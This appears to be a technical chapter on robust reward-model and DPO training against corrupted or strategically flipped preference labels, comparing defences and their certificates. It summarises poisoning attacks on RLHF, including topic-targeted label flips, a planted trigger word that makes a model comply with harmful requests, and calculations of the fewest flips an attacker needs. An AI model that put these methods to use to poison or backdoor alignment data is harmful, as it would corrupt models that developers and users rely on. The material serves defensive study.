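The example is awkward for robust training partly because the attacker and the imagined opponent act at different times. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) treat this timing as the main difference between the two traditions named in the title.

In worst-case training, the trainer chooses a model, and then the data change. The trainer can't know what the change will be, so it makes sense to prepare for the most harmful one. This is the min-max problem used so far.

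Robust statistics deals with contamination that has already happened. The adversary has to commit to a corrupted dataset, and the statistician then examines it and may be able to undo some of the damage. Blanchet and colleagues describe this approach as a min-min problem:

minimise over w the minimum, over distributions Q that could have preceded the corruption, of the average loss under Q.

The second minimization searches for a plausible clean version of the data that some model fits well. For example, when the task is to estimate an average, one choice of permitted reweightings turns the min-min estimate into the median, which a few extreme values barely affect.

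Corrupted preference labels are the second kind of problem, because someone reversed them before training began. Worst-case training takes the corrupted labels as its starting point and protects against further damage. It would fit a change in users' preferences after deployment, as in the experiments on Wasserstein DPO, because that change comes after training.

Changing from min-max to min-min doesn't fix the error on this topic. With 150 flips available, min-min lowers the total loss most by reversing 150 uncorrupted ordinary labels that the model disagrees with, since each reversal lowers it by 3 or more. This raises the ordinary gap from 3.00 to 3.40 and leaves the topic gap at −1.10. If only topic labels could change, the smallest change that would make them consistent is reversing the 50 uncorrupted ones, which would complete the attack. Min-min works when the corrupted labels are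 a minority that stands out from the clean data around them, but on this topic they are the majority.

### Why the upper bound survives

The objection about timing has a good reply. The certificate requires only that the clean distribution be in the ball, and a large enough ball contains it whether the corruption came before or after training. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) develop this view in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, where they treat the ambiguity set as a confidence set containing all the clean distributions that could plausibly have led to the recorded data.

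In their model, an adversary moves up to a share α of the clean distribution's probability anywhere, and the data are then sampled from the result. They construct a set that allows for both the corruption and the sampling error, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence and total variation, a distance that measures how much probability has moved but not how far. They prove that any well-behaved method with the same coverage guarantee must include every distribution in this set. The set is large because the data are compatible with all of those distributions.

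This also explains why worst-case methods emphasise high-loss records that robust statistics would discard. If nothing is known about the clean distribution, a strange record is as likely to be genuine as any other, so there is no reason to remove it. When Chan and colleagues assume that the clean distribution belongs to a standard family with a single unknown centre, the pathological cases disappear, and the worst-case set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's classical robust estimator.

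The bound therefore still holds after earlier corruption, but the trained model need not be close to the clean one. Chan and colleagues give an example in which 70% of the data come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and 30% from one centred at 5. With α = 0.3, a range of centres fits these data, and even an infinite sample can't narrow the range to one value. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, a model trained on clean labels would have an ordinary gap of 3.00 and as large a positive topic gap as its weights allowed. The robust model has an ordinary gap of 2.70 and a topic gap of −1.10. Its certificate correctly limits a loss but doesn't bring the weights any nearer to the clean ones.

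### The same labels can fit opposite truths

A better training method can't solve the problem from the labels alone. The recorded labels on the topic split 150 to 50, and the builder knows only that at most 150 labels in the dataset are wrong. In one case, the recorded majority is right and an attacker reversed 50 labels. In another, the minority is right and an attacker reversed 150. The dataset is identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the labels must produce the same model in both, and that model ranks the topic wrongly in one of them. Choosing between the two rankings at random would make the method wrong half the time in each case.

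Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this kind of argument into a theorem about classification. For each input they compare how far the recorded labels lean towards one answer with how far the clean labels do. With two possible answers, their relative signal strength is

(recorded probability − ½) / (clean probability − ½),

or zero if this is negative. On the ordinary comparisons the labels are clean and the signal strength is 1. On the topic, the recorded probability that a label favours the better response is 0.25 and the clean probability is 1, so the ratio is −0.5 and the signal strength is zero.

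Suppose a share ε of the data may have no usable signal. Zhu and colleagues prove that no learning rule can guarantee an error rate within ε/2 of the best possible one, however much data it has. For a topic with 2% of the data, the unavoidable excess error is 1%. They also prove that ordinary training, with no correction for noise, has an excess error of at most ε plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. In the example the excess is 2%, because the model misranks the entire topic. A method could reduce this to 1% by guessing at random on the corrupted topic, but it would have to know which topic that was.

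Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. When the chance of a wrong label can depend on both the input and the true answer, they find a minimum error proportional to the average noise rate. This minimum remains even if some inputs have a certain clean label, an assumption that makes simpler kinds of noise correctable. They conclude that learning from noisy labels requires either some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

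One such assumption is that topics resemble each other. The example gives the topic its own coefficient, so the ordinary comparisons provide no information about it. If both groups shared a single coefficient, 9,385 labels would favour the better response and 615 would oppose it, and the model would rank the topic correctly with a gap of 2.73. Real reward models fall between these two cases. A planted rule such as "prefer the less accurate answer about vaccines" conflicts with what the model has learned about accuracy elsewhere, but a flexible network can learn the exception if enough labels support it. The two-worlds argument applies fully only to preferences that can't be inferred from the rest of the data, which may include many of the contested political questions an attacker would care about.

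### Bounding the rate of misranked pairs

A certified loss of 0.241 limits the misranking rate only indirectly. Each misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so the certificate implies a misranking rate of at most 0.241/0.69, or 35%. In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gave a method for getting a much tighter bound, which calculates the worst misranking rate over the ball for a model that is already trained.

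As in the problem that Ho-Nguyen and Wright solved, every error counts the same, so the opponent starts with the cheapest records. Here the opponent can make a correctly ranked record with margin m an error either by reversing its label, at a cost of κ, or by moving its features to the nearest point where the two responses tie, at a distance of m/‖w‖\*. For a given λ ≥ 0, let each record contribute

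- 1 if the model already misranks it;
- max(0, 1 − λ × the smaller of κ and m/‖w‖\*) if it doesn't.

The worst-case misranking rate is the minimum over λ of λρ plus the average contribution. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues write this as a linear programme, and a standard solver took 0.05 seconds to solve it for 1,000 records. A second linear programme gives the best case, in which the changes to the data remove as many errors as possible. The true rate lies between the two results if the ball contains the true distribution.

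On a radar dataset, a radius of about 0.05 gave an interval from 0% to 19% that contained the true error rate with 95% probability. Only the upper limit is informative, since an error rate can't be below 0%. The dataset had no corrupted labels, so the interval reflects only sampling error.

If only labels can change, each flip of a correctly ranked record adds one error, so the worst-case misranking rate is the rate on the recorded labels plus ρ/κ, capped at 100%. This holds for a neural network of any size. In the example, the model disagrees with 465 ordinary labels and 50 topic labels, or 5.15% of the data, and 150 flips bring the bound to 6.65%. On the clean labels, it misranks 465 + 200 = 665 pairs, which is exactly 6.65%.

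The bound is as tight as possible, but it doesn't protect the topic because it gives the total number of errors, not their location. The second model ranks the topic correctly and misranks only 4.65% of the clean labels, but its bound is 7.65%, so choosing by this certificate would also select the wrong model.

Letting features move as well raises the first model's bound to about 7.7%. The opponent then targets the topic first, where the margins are smaller. In a dataset with many close comparisons, tiny feature changes would be enough to create errors, and this bound could become useless at radii where the bound on loss was still reasonable.

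The advantage of the misranking bound is that it counts a tie as an error. A model that gives every response the same reward therefore has a misranking rate of 100%, while its certified loss is an unremarkable 0.69. But the rate also includes honest disagreement, so here it can't fall below 4.65% even for a perfect ranking. It also counts a near tie as much as a confident mistake. Because it isn't convex in the model's weights, it is better suited to checking a finished model than to training one.

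### Separate bounds and limits for each topic

A builder can calculate both bounds for each topic instead of only for the whole dataset. If at most 150 labels are wrong overall, all of them might be in one topic, so the calculation for each topic should allow for up to 150 wrong labels.

| Group | Largest possible corrupted share | Bound on clean loss | Bound on misranking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
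| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.234 | 6.3% |
| Topic | 75% | 1.386 | 100% |

The topic row shows a risk that can't be seen in the overall figure of 0.241. If a group makes up a share p of the data, up to α/p of its labels can be corrupted, so an attacker can reverse most of the labels in any group smaller than 2α. That includes any topic with less than 3% of the data when α is 1.5%, and any topic with less than 10% when α is 5%.

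*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate Wasserstein radius for each group during training and minimises the worst-case loss of whichever group does worst. Its algorithm perturbs records and reweights groups much as TPO does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also allows for changes in group proportions and within each group. For evaluation, *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) calculates the worst value of a group-fairness measure over a Wasserstein ball, because the value on the observed sample alone can be fragile.

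As with TPO, putting extra weight on the worst group does not help if that group's labels are wrong. The radius allowed within the topic matters more. If the ball covers only this topic and allows only label changes, a radius of 1.5% changes the topic gap only from −1.10 to −1.02. At a radius of 25% or more, the opponent can split the topic's labels evenly, and the gap becomes zero.

The recorded majority on the topic is 75%, so if fewer than 25% of the topic's labels are wrong, more than half of the clean labels must agree with that majority. Worst-case training with a correct limit for the topic therefore learns either the majority preference in the clean labels or no preference. The pooled budget did not give this protection, because the opponent used it elsewhere.

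If the builder knows only the overall limit, every topic with less than 3% of the data would need a local limit above 50%, and the model would learn nothing about any of those topics, whether or not they were attacked. Lower local limits have to be justified by how the labels were collected. If the builder assigns prompts to annotators at random, for example, and liars supply 1.5% of the labels, a topic with 200 comparisons will contain about three false labels instead of 150. Random assignment doesn't help against someone who edits the file later, or against a bias that most annotators share.

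All of this assumes the builder chose the right groups. An attacker who reverses the labels on comparisons that mention a certain company may affect only a few comparisons in each of 50 topics, so none of the per-topic figures would look unusual.

### How many trusted labels it takes

Trusted labels are the most direct way to tell the two worlds apart. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which most records may be bad. If half of the data are real and half are fake, the fake half can be an exact but shifted copy of the real half, and no analysis can identify which is which. The paper shows that an algorithm can often still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A small verified sample is then enough to select the right answer, and the number of verified records needed grows only with the logarithm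 of the list's length.

In the example, the topic has two candidate answers, and one trusted label is enough to choose between them because all the clean labels agree. If the true reward gap were 1, honest people would choose the better response only 73% of the time, and a majority vote would need 11 trusted labels to be right with 95% probability. With 100 doubtful topics, there are 2^100 possible combinations of answers, but the logarithm of the number of combinations grows only in proportion to the number of topics. Eleven labels for each topic would total 1,100, and on average about five topics would still be wrong.

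A random audit of the whole dataset uses its labels less efficiently. Of 1,000 comparisons, about 20 would be on the topic, and a trusted judge would disagree with about 15 of those labels. The judge would also disagree with about 90 of the other labels, because honest annotators differ. The attack would be hard to notice from the total number of disagreements, but sorting them by topic would make it obvious.

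Later work extends these results in ways that matter for preference data. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that some verified data makes it possible to learn a simple threshold rule even when most crowd workers are adversarial, provided that the others make only a limited amount of random error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that trusted records can only be used to choose an answer from a given list, so if every answer on the list is rough, the final one will be too. It therefore looks for short lists that contain a more accurate answer. The number of trusted records can be much smaller than the number of features, which is encouraging for reward models with thousands of features.

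## Testing against targeted flips and choosing a defence that corrects labels

In the hypothetical example with 10,000 comparisons, an attacker reversed the model's ranking of a whole topic by flipping 150 labels. Researchers have run similar attacks on real preference data and worked out how many flips a given result requires. They have also tested methods that try to undo existing corruption, which worst-case training does not do.

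### What poisoning experiments have achieved

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) tested what happens if the software that trains a reward model secretly reverses the labels on one topic. They took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and used a classifier that identified a quarter of them as related to hate speech. They reversed some or all of the labels in that quarter, trained two small reward models and measured their accuracy on HH-RLHF's clean test set.

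| Topic labels reversed | Share of all labels | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Even with every label on the topic reversed, average accuracy fell by only 6.7 and 3.3 points. If hate speech also makes up a quarter of the test set and accuracy elsewhere stayed the same, accuracy on the topic fell by about 27 and 13 points. Entezami and Naseh did not report accuracy by topic, but they plotted the scores that the models gave to texts related to hate speech. The poisoned models generally scored these texts higher than the clean models did. With half the topic's labels reversed, GPT-2 lost less than a point, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

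An attack can also target a general behaviour, such as response length. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) used an existing attack to lengthen responses by reversing 5% of the labels before DPO training. Responses from three models with up to 13 billion parameters became 25% to 44% longer on one dataset and 55% to 163% longer on HH-RLHF.

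Earlier experiments had achieved narrower aims with less poisoned data. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr (*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*) used poisoned preferences to plant a secret word that made a model comply with harmful requests. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues (*Best-of-Venom*) made models mention a chosen entity with a chosen sentiment by adding poisoned pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the dataset. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, also from 2024, reported a 100% success rate in its most extreme case with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

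These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the attackers had different aims and some could write new responses. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses attackers who can add any preference pairs, and derives upper and lower bounds on how many pairs they need to produce a chosen model. The number depends on the size of the existing dataset and on how far the chosen model is from the starting one. An attacker who can only reverse existing labels has less freedom, but the effect of each reversal is easier to calculate.

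### Why each flip has a fixed effect

In a linear reward model, reversing a label raises the loss by the margin, y w·x. This is linear in the weights, so its gradient is always yx. A flip therefore shifts the gradient of the total loss by the same vector throughout training.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this for log-linear DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. In that setting, a response's log-probability is linear in fixed features, apart from a term that makes the probabilities add up to one. The shift is then β times the feature difference, with the sign of the original label. They also give a version for linear reward models. In a neural network, the shift still has an exact formula, but its value changes with the weights.

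Training ends where the gradients of all the records, plus that of any penalty, sum to zero. Suppose an attacker wants it to end at particular weights. On clean data, the total gradient at those weights is some vector g, which is not zero unless clean training would have ended there anyway. The reversed labels have to supply shifts that add up to −g. If each response's features have length at most 1, no single shift is longer than 2β, so the attacker needs at least

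‖g‖ / (2β) flips.

In the earlier example, the topic has 200 comparisons and its own coefficient. With β = 1, each flip shifts the gradient by 1. At a topic gap of −1.10, the clean gradient has length 200 × 0.75 = 150, so moving the gap there takes exactly 150 flips. Reducing the gap to zero takes 100 flips, and pushing it to −3 takes 191. The general formula allows for shifts of length 2, so it guarantees only that a gap of −1.10 takes at least 75 flips. The other 9,800 comparisons don't affect these figures, and adding ten million more like them wouldn't protect the topic.

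Flips that pull in different directions partly cancel, so an attacker may need more flips than the formula suggests. Yang and colleagues add a certificate that accounts for the highest similarity between any two shifts, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel). The highest similarity was 0.807 in a random sample of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public dataset drawn from Reddit. At that value, the certificate raises the minimum number of flips by only about 11% when the number of flips is large. In a subset selected for low similarity, the highest value was 0.263, which nearly doubles the minimum.

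### Ruling out a target or bounding a loss

Unlike a worst-case loss, this result certifies that no set of K flips can make training end at a given model. A worst-case loss of 0.241 allowed the topic in the example to be completely misranked, whereas the minimum-flip bound shows that a gap of −1.10 takes 150 flips.

The minimum-flip bound covers only the target being checked. Showing that 150 flips can't produce a gap of −3 doesn't rule out a gap of −1, which may be enough for an attacker. The worst-case loss covers every outcome at once but gives much less information about each one. The minimum-flip bound also depends on the clean gradient, which nobody can calculate from corrupted data. It is most useful for planning, when a builder has a trusted dataset and wants to know how exposed a topic would be if some of its labels changed.

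The fixed shift also limits which models clean data could have produced. If at most K labels are wrong, correcting them shifts the recorded gradient by at most 2βK. The model that clean data would have produced must therefore have a gradient of length at most 2βK on the recorded labels, and a builder can check this for any candidate. On the topic in the example, where each shift has length 1, the check rules out every positive gap if fewer than 50 labels are wrong. If 150 may be wrong, it cannot rule out any gap, positive or negative, which is the two-worlds problem again.

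Kusaka and colleagues take a different approach to finding the fewest flips an attacker needs. When a reward model uses fixed features, the labels affect its fit only through one total for each feature. A dataset with 160,800 comparisons and 4,096 features has far more labels than totals, so many different sets of flips produce the same reward model. An attacker only has to make the smallest of these sets of flips.

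Their lower bound starts from any attack that achieves the desired result. Let d be the list of changes it makes to the label probabilities, and let p be the part of d that affects the totals. Every attack with the same result must change the labels by at least

(sum of the squares of p) / (largest absolute value in p).

In the topic example, changing 150 of the 200 probabilities by 1 has the same effect on training as changing all 200 by 0.75. The bound is therefore 200 × 0.75² / 0.75 = 150, the same as before. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can adjust probabilities continuously and that the reward model minimises its expected loss exactly.

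Their calculation reduced the number of flips in the length attack by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF and by 8% to 13% on a dataset with 73,907 comparisons. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. For the smallest model on HH-RLHF, using 30% fewer flips cut the increase in length from 55% to 27%. The calculation didn't reduce the number of flips on a dataset with 3,820 comparisons, because fewer than 3,100 were used for training and the models had more features than that. A richer set of fixed features can therefore force an attacker to flip more labels, though this guarantee doesn't extend to networks that learn their features during training. The redundancy also means that a different pattern of flips may have the same effect, so a builder can't rely on recognising the pattern of a known attack.

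### Correcting for random flips

The best-known correction, rDPO, comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (*Provably Robust DPO*, 2024). It assumes that each label flipped independently with a known probability ε below one half. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, include it among their comparisons and give its loss, which simplifies to

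log(1 + exp(−m)) − m × ε/(1 − 2ε).

The extra term cancels the effect of random flips on average, so the expected training loss equals the clean loss. With ε = 0.3, the term is −0.75m.

rDPO's correction is almost the opposite of the label penalty in TPO, which adds ρm to the loss when the margin m is positive. Random flips make preferences look weaker in the data than they are, so rDPO increases the model's confidence to compensate, while worst-case training reduces it.

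The correction can strengthen the wrong ranking when labels are planted. On the example topic, 25% of the recorded labels favour the better response. If the builder assumes a flip rate of 30%, the corrected share is (0.25 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6), or −12.5%. Because this share is negative, the loss has no minimum, and training widens the reward gap in favour of the worse response as far as the weights allow.

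### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Other methods look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. R3M, from Bukharin and colleagues, gives every comparison its own adjustment δ, which is added to the margin m, and adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss. Most adjustments should be zero, and the exceptions mark suspected errors. A label's pull on the margin is normally 1/(1 + exp(m)), which approaches 1 when the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. With the best δ, R3M limits this pull to λ, so a contradicted label still affects training but can't dominate it.

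When most of the labels on a topic are planted, R3M with λ = 0.1 treats the 50 remaining clean labels as outliers and moves the topic gap from −1.10 to −3.37. It also treats honest disagreement on the ordinary comparisons as possible corruption, which raises the gap there from 3.00 to 5.30. The theoretical guarantee that R3M can learn the true reward and identify the wrong labels requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't cover a liar who supplies a constant 5% of the labels.

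*RE-PO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights it accordingly during training, then repeats the process with the updated model. If the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and training uses the whole population of data, the method recovers each annotator's true reliability. It improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of response quality, by up to 7 percentage points. The method could help against an annotator who often mislabels, but one who lies only on one topic can look reliable everywhere else.

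Dr.DPO also gives less weight to labels with a high loss, without estimating their reliability. All three methods depend on the model being right more often than the label when the two disagree.

### Wasserstein sets that allow for outliers

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) keeps a worst-case set but allows a share ε of the records to be arbitrary, in addition to small movements of the rest. The radius then has to cover only the small movements, whereas with the ordinary Wasserstein ball a few invented records with extreme features can require a very large radius. The allowance matters less for reversed labels, because flipping a label moves a record a distance of at most κ.

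They bound the excess loss, which is how much worse the trained model does on clean data than the best available model. This is more informative than an upper limit on the loss itself because it separates the effects of corruption from unavoidable disagreement. The guarantee holds only if the spread of the clean distribution is limited.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) studies a related problem in which some of the training data are corrupted and the builder also wants protection against a later shift in the data. The paper's algorithm estimates the worst-case loss around the clean distribution, rather than the corrupted one, with an error proportional to √ε. It applies to linear models with losses such as the logistic loss.

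Neither guarantee is likely to protect a small topic. For ε = 1.5%, √ε is 0.12, before any constants. In the example, correcting the topic gap from −1.10 to +1.10 lowered the average clean loss by only 0.022, so an error of 0.12 in the average is too large to distinguish the two models.

### Removing the comparisons that matter most

Trim-K, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose in the second of their papers, deletes the comparisons with the longest feature differences, since flips there shift the gradient the most. A builder who assumes at most K flips deletes K comparisons and trains on the rest, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. Reversing a label doesn't change the length of the feature difference, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence which comparisons the builder deletes. Soft-Trim-K keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

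The guarantee limits how far the resulting model can be from the one that ordinary DPO would learn from clean labels, for every possible set of K flips. It has two sources of error. Deleting comparisons changes what the model learns even if all the labels are correct, and some flipped labels may remain. If S is the sum of the K largest shifts, δ is the largest remaining shift and N is the number of comparisons, the average gradient is wrong by at most

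(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

For ordinary DPO with no defence, the same reasoning gives a limit of S/N, which is lower than Trim-K's unless δ is zero. The computable guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer Trim-K. A sharper version uses the actual effect of deleting the comparisons instead of a limit on it, but calculating that effect requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods, so the case for Trim-K has to come from experiments.

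| Method | Main assumption | Treatment of labels | What the theory bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only worst case | At most a known share is wrong | Penalises confident agreement | Average clean loss |
| rDPO | Random flips at a known rate | Amplifies the recorded preference | Error caused by random flips |
| R3M | Wrong labels are rare outliers | Limits the pull of contradicted labels | Error in the reward, if outliers become rarer as data grow |
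| RE-PO | Model probabilities are well calibrated | Weights labels by estimated reliability | Error in annotator reliability, in an ideal setting |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | A known share is arbitrary and clean data have limited spread | Allows for outliers in the worst-case set | Excess clean loss |
| Contaminated-data training | A known share is arbitrary and clean data have limited spread | Filters the influence of outliers | Error in the clean worst-case loss |
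| Trim-K | At most K flips, with fixed features | Deletes the longest feature differences | Distance from the model trained on clean labels |

### Trim-K with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear models on 160,000 SHP comparisons with 384 features and reversed 48,000 of the labels, or 30%. They describe this rate as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. For high-impact flips, they reversed the labels of the comparisons with the longest feature-difference vectors. They chose targeted flips to move the model as far from its starting point as clean training would, but in the opposite direction.

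The score is the KL divergence from the model that ordinary DPO learns from clean labels, averaged over 5,000 prompts with 100 candidate responses each. Lower is better, and zero means the two models behave identically on these candidates.

| Method | No flips | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
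| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KL variant | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K's best result, a fall from 0.155 to 0.018, comes from the most favourable test possible. The attack and the defence rank comparisons the same way, so Trim-K deleted every flipped label. The remaining 0.018 comes from deleting 30% of the data. Trim-K has the same score on clean data if the builder wrongly assumes 48,000 flips. The zeros for Trim-K and rDPO in the first column hold only if the builder knows there was no attack.

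Against targeted flips, Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. It deleted 20,232 of the flipped labels, or 42%, but also 27,768 correct ones, including many of the most informative. The share of wrong labels fell from 30% to about 25%. This overstates the improvement because in 35,256 comparisons the two responses had identical features, so their labels had no effect on training and the attack had no reason to flip them. Among the comparisons that could affect the model, the share fell only from 38% to 36%.

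The figure of 0.118 therefore depends on a quadratic penalty that discourages the weights from moving away from their starting point. The penalty alone lowers the score from 0.289 to 0.1296, and adding Trim-K lowers it a further 9.3%, to 0.1176. In a control experiment, deleting the same number of comparisons at random scored 0.0090 worse than Trim-K, so most of the small additional gain comes from choosing comparisons by their impact.

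rDPO was by far the best method against random flips, where its assumption holds. But when the flips were targeted, its divergence was almost four times that of undefended DPO, even though it was given the correct flip rate of 30%.

### Smaller attacks and a wrong guess about K

Yang and colleagues reduced the number of targeted flips in further tests on three datasets, each with 6,000 training comparisons. The scores from these tests use only two candidate responses for each prompt, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

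| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Penalty only | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

With 5% of the labels flipped, the defence moved the model further from the clean one than the attack did. With 20% flipped, the defence helped, but the penalty alone did about as well. Attacks on 5% of the labels could still do harm. The attacker in these tests wanted to reverse everything the model had learned, and 5% wasn't enough for that, but the same number of flips could reverse every label on a topic with 300 comparisons. The tests don't cover that kind of attack.

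Yang and colleagues also fixed the attack at 20% and varied the number of flips the builder assumed, from none to 32%. Trim-K with the penalty was better than undefended DPO at every setting, mainly because of the penalty. Without the penalty, a larger K generally made the results worse. On HH-RLHF, divergence rose from 0.082 at K = 0 to 0.110 at 32%.

They then selected K by comparing each model with the clean one on held-out prompts, which a builder with only corrupted data couldn't do. Even so, only 15 of the 36 selected values were at least as large as the true number of flips, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the other 21. A cross-validated radius has the same problem.

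A small nonlinear model gave similar results with 30% of labels flipped. The penalty reduced the average divergence from 0.213 to 0.141, and adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115. Trim-K without the penalty raised it to 0.297. In this model, the size of each flip's effect changed during training, and recalculating it every 500 steps lowered the best result to 0.106.

### What the penalty results say about Wasserstein training

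Wasserstein DPO had the lowest score against targeted flips, 0.103, but its score was almost the same in every column. It was already 0.096 away from the clean model with no attack. A model that ignored the labels would also get the same score in every column, so consistency alone is not evidence of a good defence.

In a log-linear model, the gradient penalty that Wasserstein DPO uses is very similar to a quadratic penalty. As Yang and colleagues implemented it, it adds

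0.02 × (average of 1/(1 + exp(m))²) × (distance from the starting weights)².

At the start of training, every margin is zero and the average is 0.25, so Wasserstein DPO's coefficient on the squared distance is 0.005. This is ten times the separate quadratic penalty's coefficient of 0.0005, but Wasserstein DPO's penalty weakens as the margins grow. Wasserstein DPO probably scores low under attack because it lets the model move so little.

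The comparison shows that limiting the weights can reduce the damage from planted labels, though it makes results worse when there are none. It is weak evidence about Wasserstein-robust training in general. Yang and colleagues used only one strength for each penalty, and other strengths might change the ranking. No method in the table minimised the worst case over label changes, with either a pooled budget or a budget for each pair. Jian and Yang's label penalty, which did well in their own tests with many targeted flips, would be a useful addition.

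The score also measures distance from the clean model, which a Wasserstein certificate doesn't bound.

### A test protocol

A fair test must give every attack the same number of flips and show where the resulting errors occur. It also needs clean labels to score against, so the builder should start with comparisons that a trusted judge has labelled.

1. Divide the data into topics and set aside at least 100 clean comparisons for each. That is enough to estimate a topic's misranking rate to within about 10 points.
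2. Reverse 1%, 2% and 5% of the training labels, using three patterns for each budget. Random flips represent carelessness. High-impact flips should have two versions, one for the longest feature differences and one for the largest reward gaps, so that no defence benefits from using the same ranking as the attack. Topic-concentrated flips should use the whole budget on one topic, and the test should repeat this for several topics of different sizes.
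3. Train each method on every corrupted version and on the clean data. Choose its settings using only the labels that a builder would have in practice, and try assumed corruption rates of half, equal to and twice the true rate.
4. Include ordinary training, a plain weight penalty and random deletion as controls. Without them, it is easy to credit a complicated defence with gains that come from a simple penalty.
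5. Report clean loss and the misranking rate for the whole dataset, for each topic and for the worst topic. For a method with a certificate, report the bound next to the clean loss as well.

If the bound is exact and the assumed share is large enough, the clean loss on the recorded pairs can't exceed the bound, so any violation indicates a mistake in the code. If training uses an approximation, a violation shows that the approximation underestimated the worst case.

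In the example with 10,000 comparisons, ordinary training on clean labels gives an average clean loss of 0.187. Flipping 150 labels at random raises it to about 0.189, and the model still ranks the topic correctly. Flipping 150 labels all on the topic reverses that ranking but raises the average loss only to 0.215, which could be mistaken for normal variation between training runs.

Because an attack can span several topics, the test should also include groups based on features of the responses, such as length, tone or named organisations. The defence's designers shouldn't know in advance which groups the attack will target.

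## When annotators choose labels to influence the model

A strategic annotator labels only the comparisons they receive, and misreports only when they expect a false label to bring the finished model's behavior closer to what they prefer. The number of false labels therefore depends on the incentives that training creates, whereas an attacker with a flip budget can reverse a fixed number of labels and has every reason to use the whole budget.

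In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, an annotator lies by choosing false reward weights and answering every comparison according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities that those weights imply. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get more expected reward from the finished model by using false weights instead of their true ones, whatever the others report. It is ε-strategyproof if lying can raise that reward by at most ε.

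### How a labeller gains by misreporting

Suppose two labellers judge responses by two features, and training selects the response with the highest total reward. Response A has features (½, ½) and response B has (¾, 0). Labeller 1 values only the first feature and labeller 2 only the second. If both are honest, A's total is 1 and B's is ¾, so A wins and labeller 1 gets a reward of ½. If labeller 1 instead reports weights of (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature, A's reported total falls to ½ and B's stays at ¾, so B wins and labeller 1 gets ¾.

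Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that Pessimistic Social Welfare is not strategyproof. This method scores each candidate model by the lowest total reward consistent with the data. With unlimited data, that score becomes the ordinary total. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller. If labeller 2 instead values both features at ½, A gives ½ to each labeller, while B gives ¾ to labeller 1 and ⅜ to labeller 2. MaxMin-RLHF therefore chooses A. But if labeller 1 again reports (1, −1), A appears to give labeller 1 zero reward, so the method chooses B. Optimising for the worst case doesn't prevent manipulation here because a labeller gains influence by appearing badly off.

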